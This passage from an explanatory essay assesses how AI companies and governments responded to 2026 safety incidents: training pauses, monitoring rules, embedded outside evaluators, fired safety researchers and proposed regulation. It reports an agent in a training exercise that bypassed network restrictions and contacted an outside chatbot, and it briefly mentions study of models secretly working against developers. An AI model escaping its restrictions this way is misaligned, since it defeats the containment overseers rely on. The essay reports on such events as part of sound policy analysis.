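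Liability works best when the company can pay for the harm. An airline's insurers can compensate the families of 300 passengers, but no AI company could compensate the world for a pandemic.

**Independent investigators.** OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR published a detailed report within about six weeks. By contrast, when an airliner crashes in the United States, the safety board has a legal right to the wreckage, records and witnesses, whether or not the airline agrees.

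### "You just don't build it"

LeCun told an audience in Paris in June 2023 that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". This keeps people safe only if developers notice the danger in time and are willing to stop, and if other developers don't build the same thing.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it introduced new monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff would then have to stop the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

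On 20 September an agent in a training exercise had to find obscure information without the internet. It bypassed the network restrictions and sent an outside chatbot a series of requests for help. The automatic shut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That was five times the limit in the August rules.

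OpenAI then did much of what LeCun would expect. It stopped the run and soon paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules the company has adopted since the Hugging Face breach. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find the gaps. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it for their work and another before the public can use it. OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

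These costs and improvements are real, but OpenAI makes every one of these decisions. An internal advisory group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but nobody outside the organisation has to agree to them.

LeCun also assumes people can recognise an unsafe system before they build it. OpenAI discovered the problem in September, while it was training the system. By November, according to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with these debates, which is a lot for a news story but doesn't tell us what share of the staff had these doubts.

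Several employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI answered that its new requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when doing so is expensive. The point about internal models matters for LeCun's argument because it means that a developer that decides not to sell a model still has to control the copies it uses itself.

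Competition makes it harder for AI companies to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that its pause had put it at a disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Marks, an Anthropic researcher, told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

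Early in the year, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give way in a dispute over safety limits. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced it would supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its agreement left too much room for military use.

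### What outside evaluators can see

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

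METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only to certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are designed. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

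Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but conceded that the parallel was imperfect. One difference is the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the step but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the paperwork. A more important difference is that bank examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave, while METR is inside Anthropic by invitation.

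In September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the access of employees. The agreements it announced on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, are narrower. Mowshowitz sets out the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR had proposed a broader survey.
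- Apollo has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own safety tests, and cannot tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

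None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mowshowitz still considers them good choices and is glad the work is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange it. The terms also give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI can't demand that a finding be cut simply because it is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

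### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

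OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher. A week later the company dismissed them. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

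The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak said he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was part of his work. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three had warned colleagues about possible new designs that would make AI more capable but harder to understand.

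A company has good reason to protect designs that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal, and disappearing messages make it hard to check what somebody passed on. But OpenAI has not published its evidence, so neither outsiders nor its remaining employees can be sure which account is right. Some employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which the researchers wrote that they feared.

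Since 1976, American aviation has reduced this problem by letting pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report safety issues confidentially to NASA, which does not employ them or regulate airlines. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. AI companies have no industry-wide equivalent.

### What governments have done

President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction as a hoax. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to accept independent evaluation. The accord probably helped bring about the evaluations at OpenAI, which cited it when announcing them. However, the companies largely decide how to fulfil their pledge.

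OpenAI agrees that pledges are not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's head of global affairs writes that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. He asks Congress for compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reports. He also wants companies to notify any organisation whose systems their AI breaks into.

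Dario Amodei went further in November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. This does happen, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety reports, the cost of which would ruin a small one. But a power to block training would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The objection would have more force if Congress set the threshold so low that start-ups had to comply.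 Lehane wants the federal rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories.

A few hours after Amodei published his plan, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human abilities. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that people could lose control of even a system with the right aims if they could no longer understand it. They suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But OpenAI's perplexity scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The ozone treaty, by contrast, worked partly because scientists in any country could measure the air. InfoCom also notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

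Congress had passed no such law by late November. Senator Chris Murphy had accused the companies in September of a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios, and Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his call for an AI kill switch. After the reports of staff fears, Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the following year "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

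The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has used its existing powers to seek information from AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might punish a company for misleading customers about safety. However, companies do not need its approval to train a dangerous model.

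Rules in one country may only shift the danger to another. In September the United States announced talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

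The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for hope about AI. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and agreed to stop most nuclear tests. But they could detect each other's atmospheric explosions from far away, and a secret AI training run would be harder to detect.

### Two readings of 2026

An optimist can point out how quickly companies and governments reacted. Within five months of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had paused twice and rewritten its rules, and outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. California had sued, a federal agency had opened an inquiry, and two rival governments had begun to talk. Britain, by comparison, took more than 30 years to act on asbestos dust. The companies also stopped when they saw trouble, before anyone had died and although no law required it.

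If this reading is right, the checks will become stronger with practice. We would then expect the automatic shut-off to work when the next agent escapes, or staff to stop the run within the time the rules allow. We would also expect evaluators to publish findings that embarrass their hosts without losing access, and Congress to turn the voluntary rules into law, as it did with aviation.

A critic can accept all these events and still be unimpressed. The companies chose when to pause and when to resume. They decide what evaluators may see, and most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from their own disclosures. The August rules failed a month after OpenAI announced them. Such a critic would say that the companies have stopped only when they had fairly little to lose, and that their rules are written for earlier models.

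If the critic is right, companies will keep pauses short and resume before outsiders have confirmed the cause, as the airline did with the Comet. They will narrow their promises of access when they spell out the details, as Altman did. More incidents will come to light through victims, lawsuits and leaks than through the companies' own reports. Companies will also lower their standards when a competitor takes the lead or investors lose patience.

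The two readings differ most clearly when holding a model back would be expensive. Suppose a company has a model worth billions of dollars a year, its evaluators cannot show that the model is safe, and a competitor is about to release something similar. The optimist expects the company to hold the model back until the safety work is done, while the critic expects it to find a reason to release the model unless a regulator can forbid it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for the optimist, but it was a mild test because the company had another model on sale within weeks.
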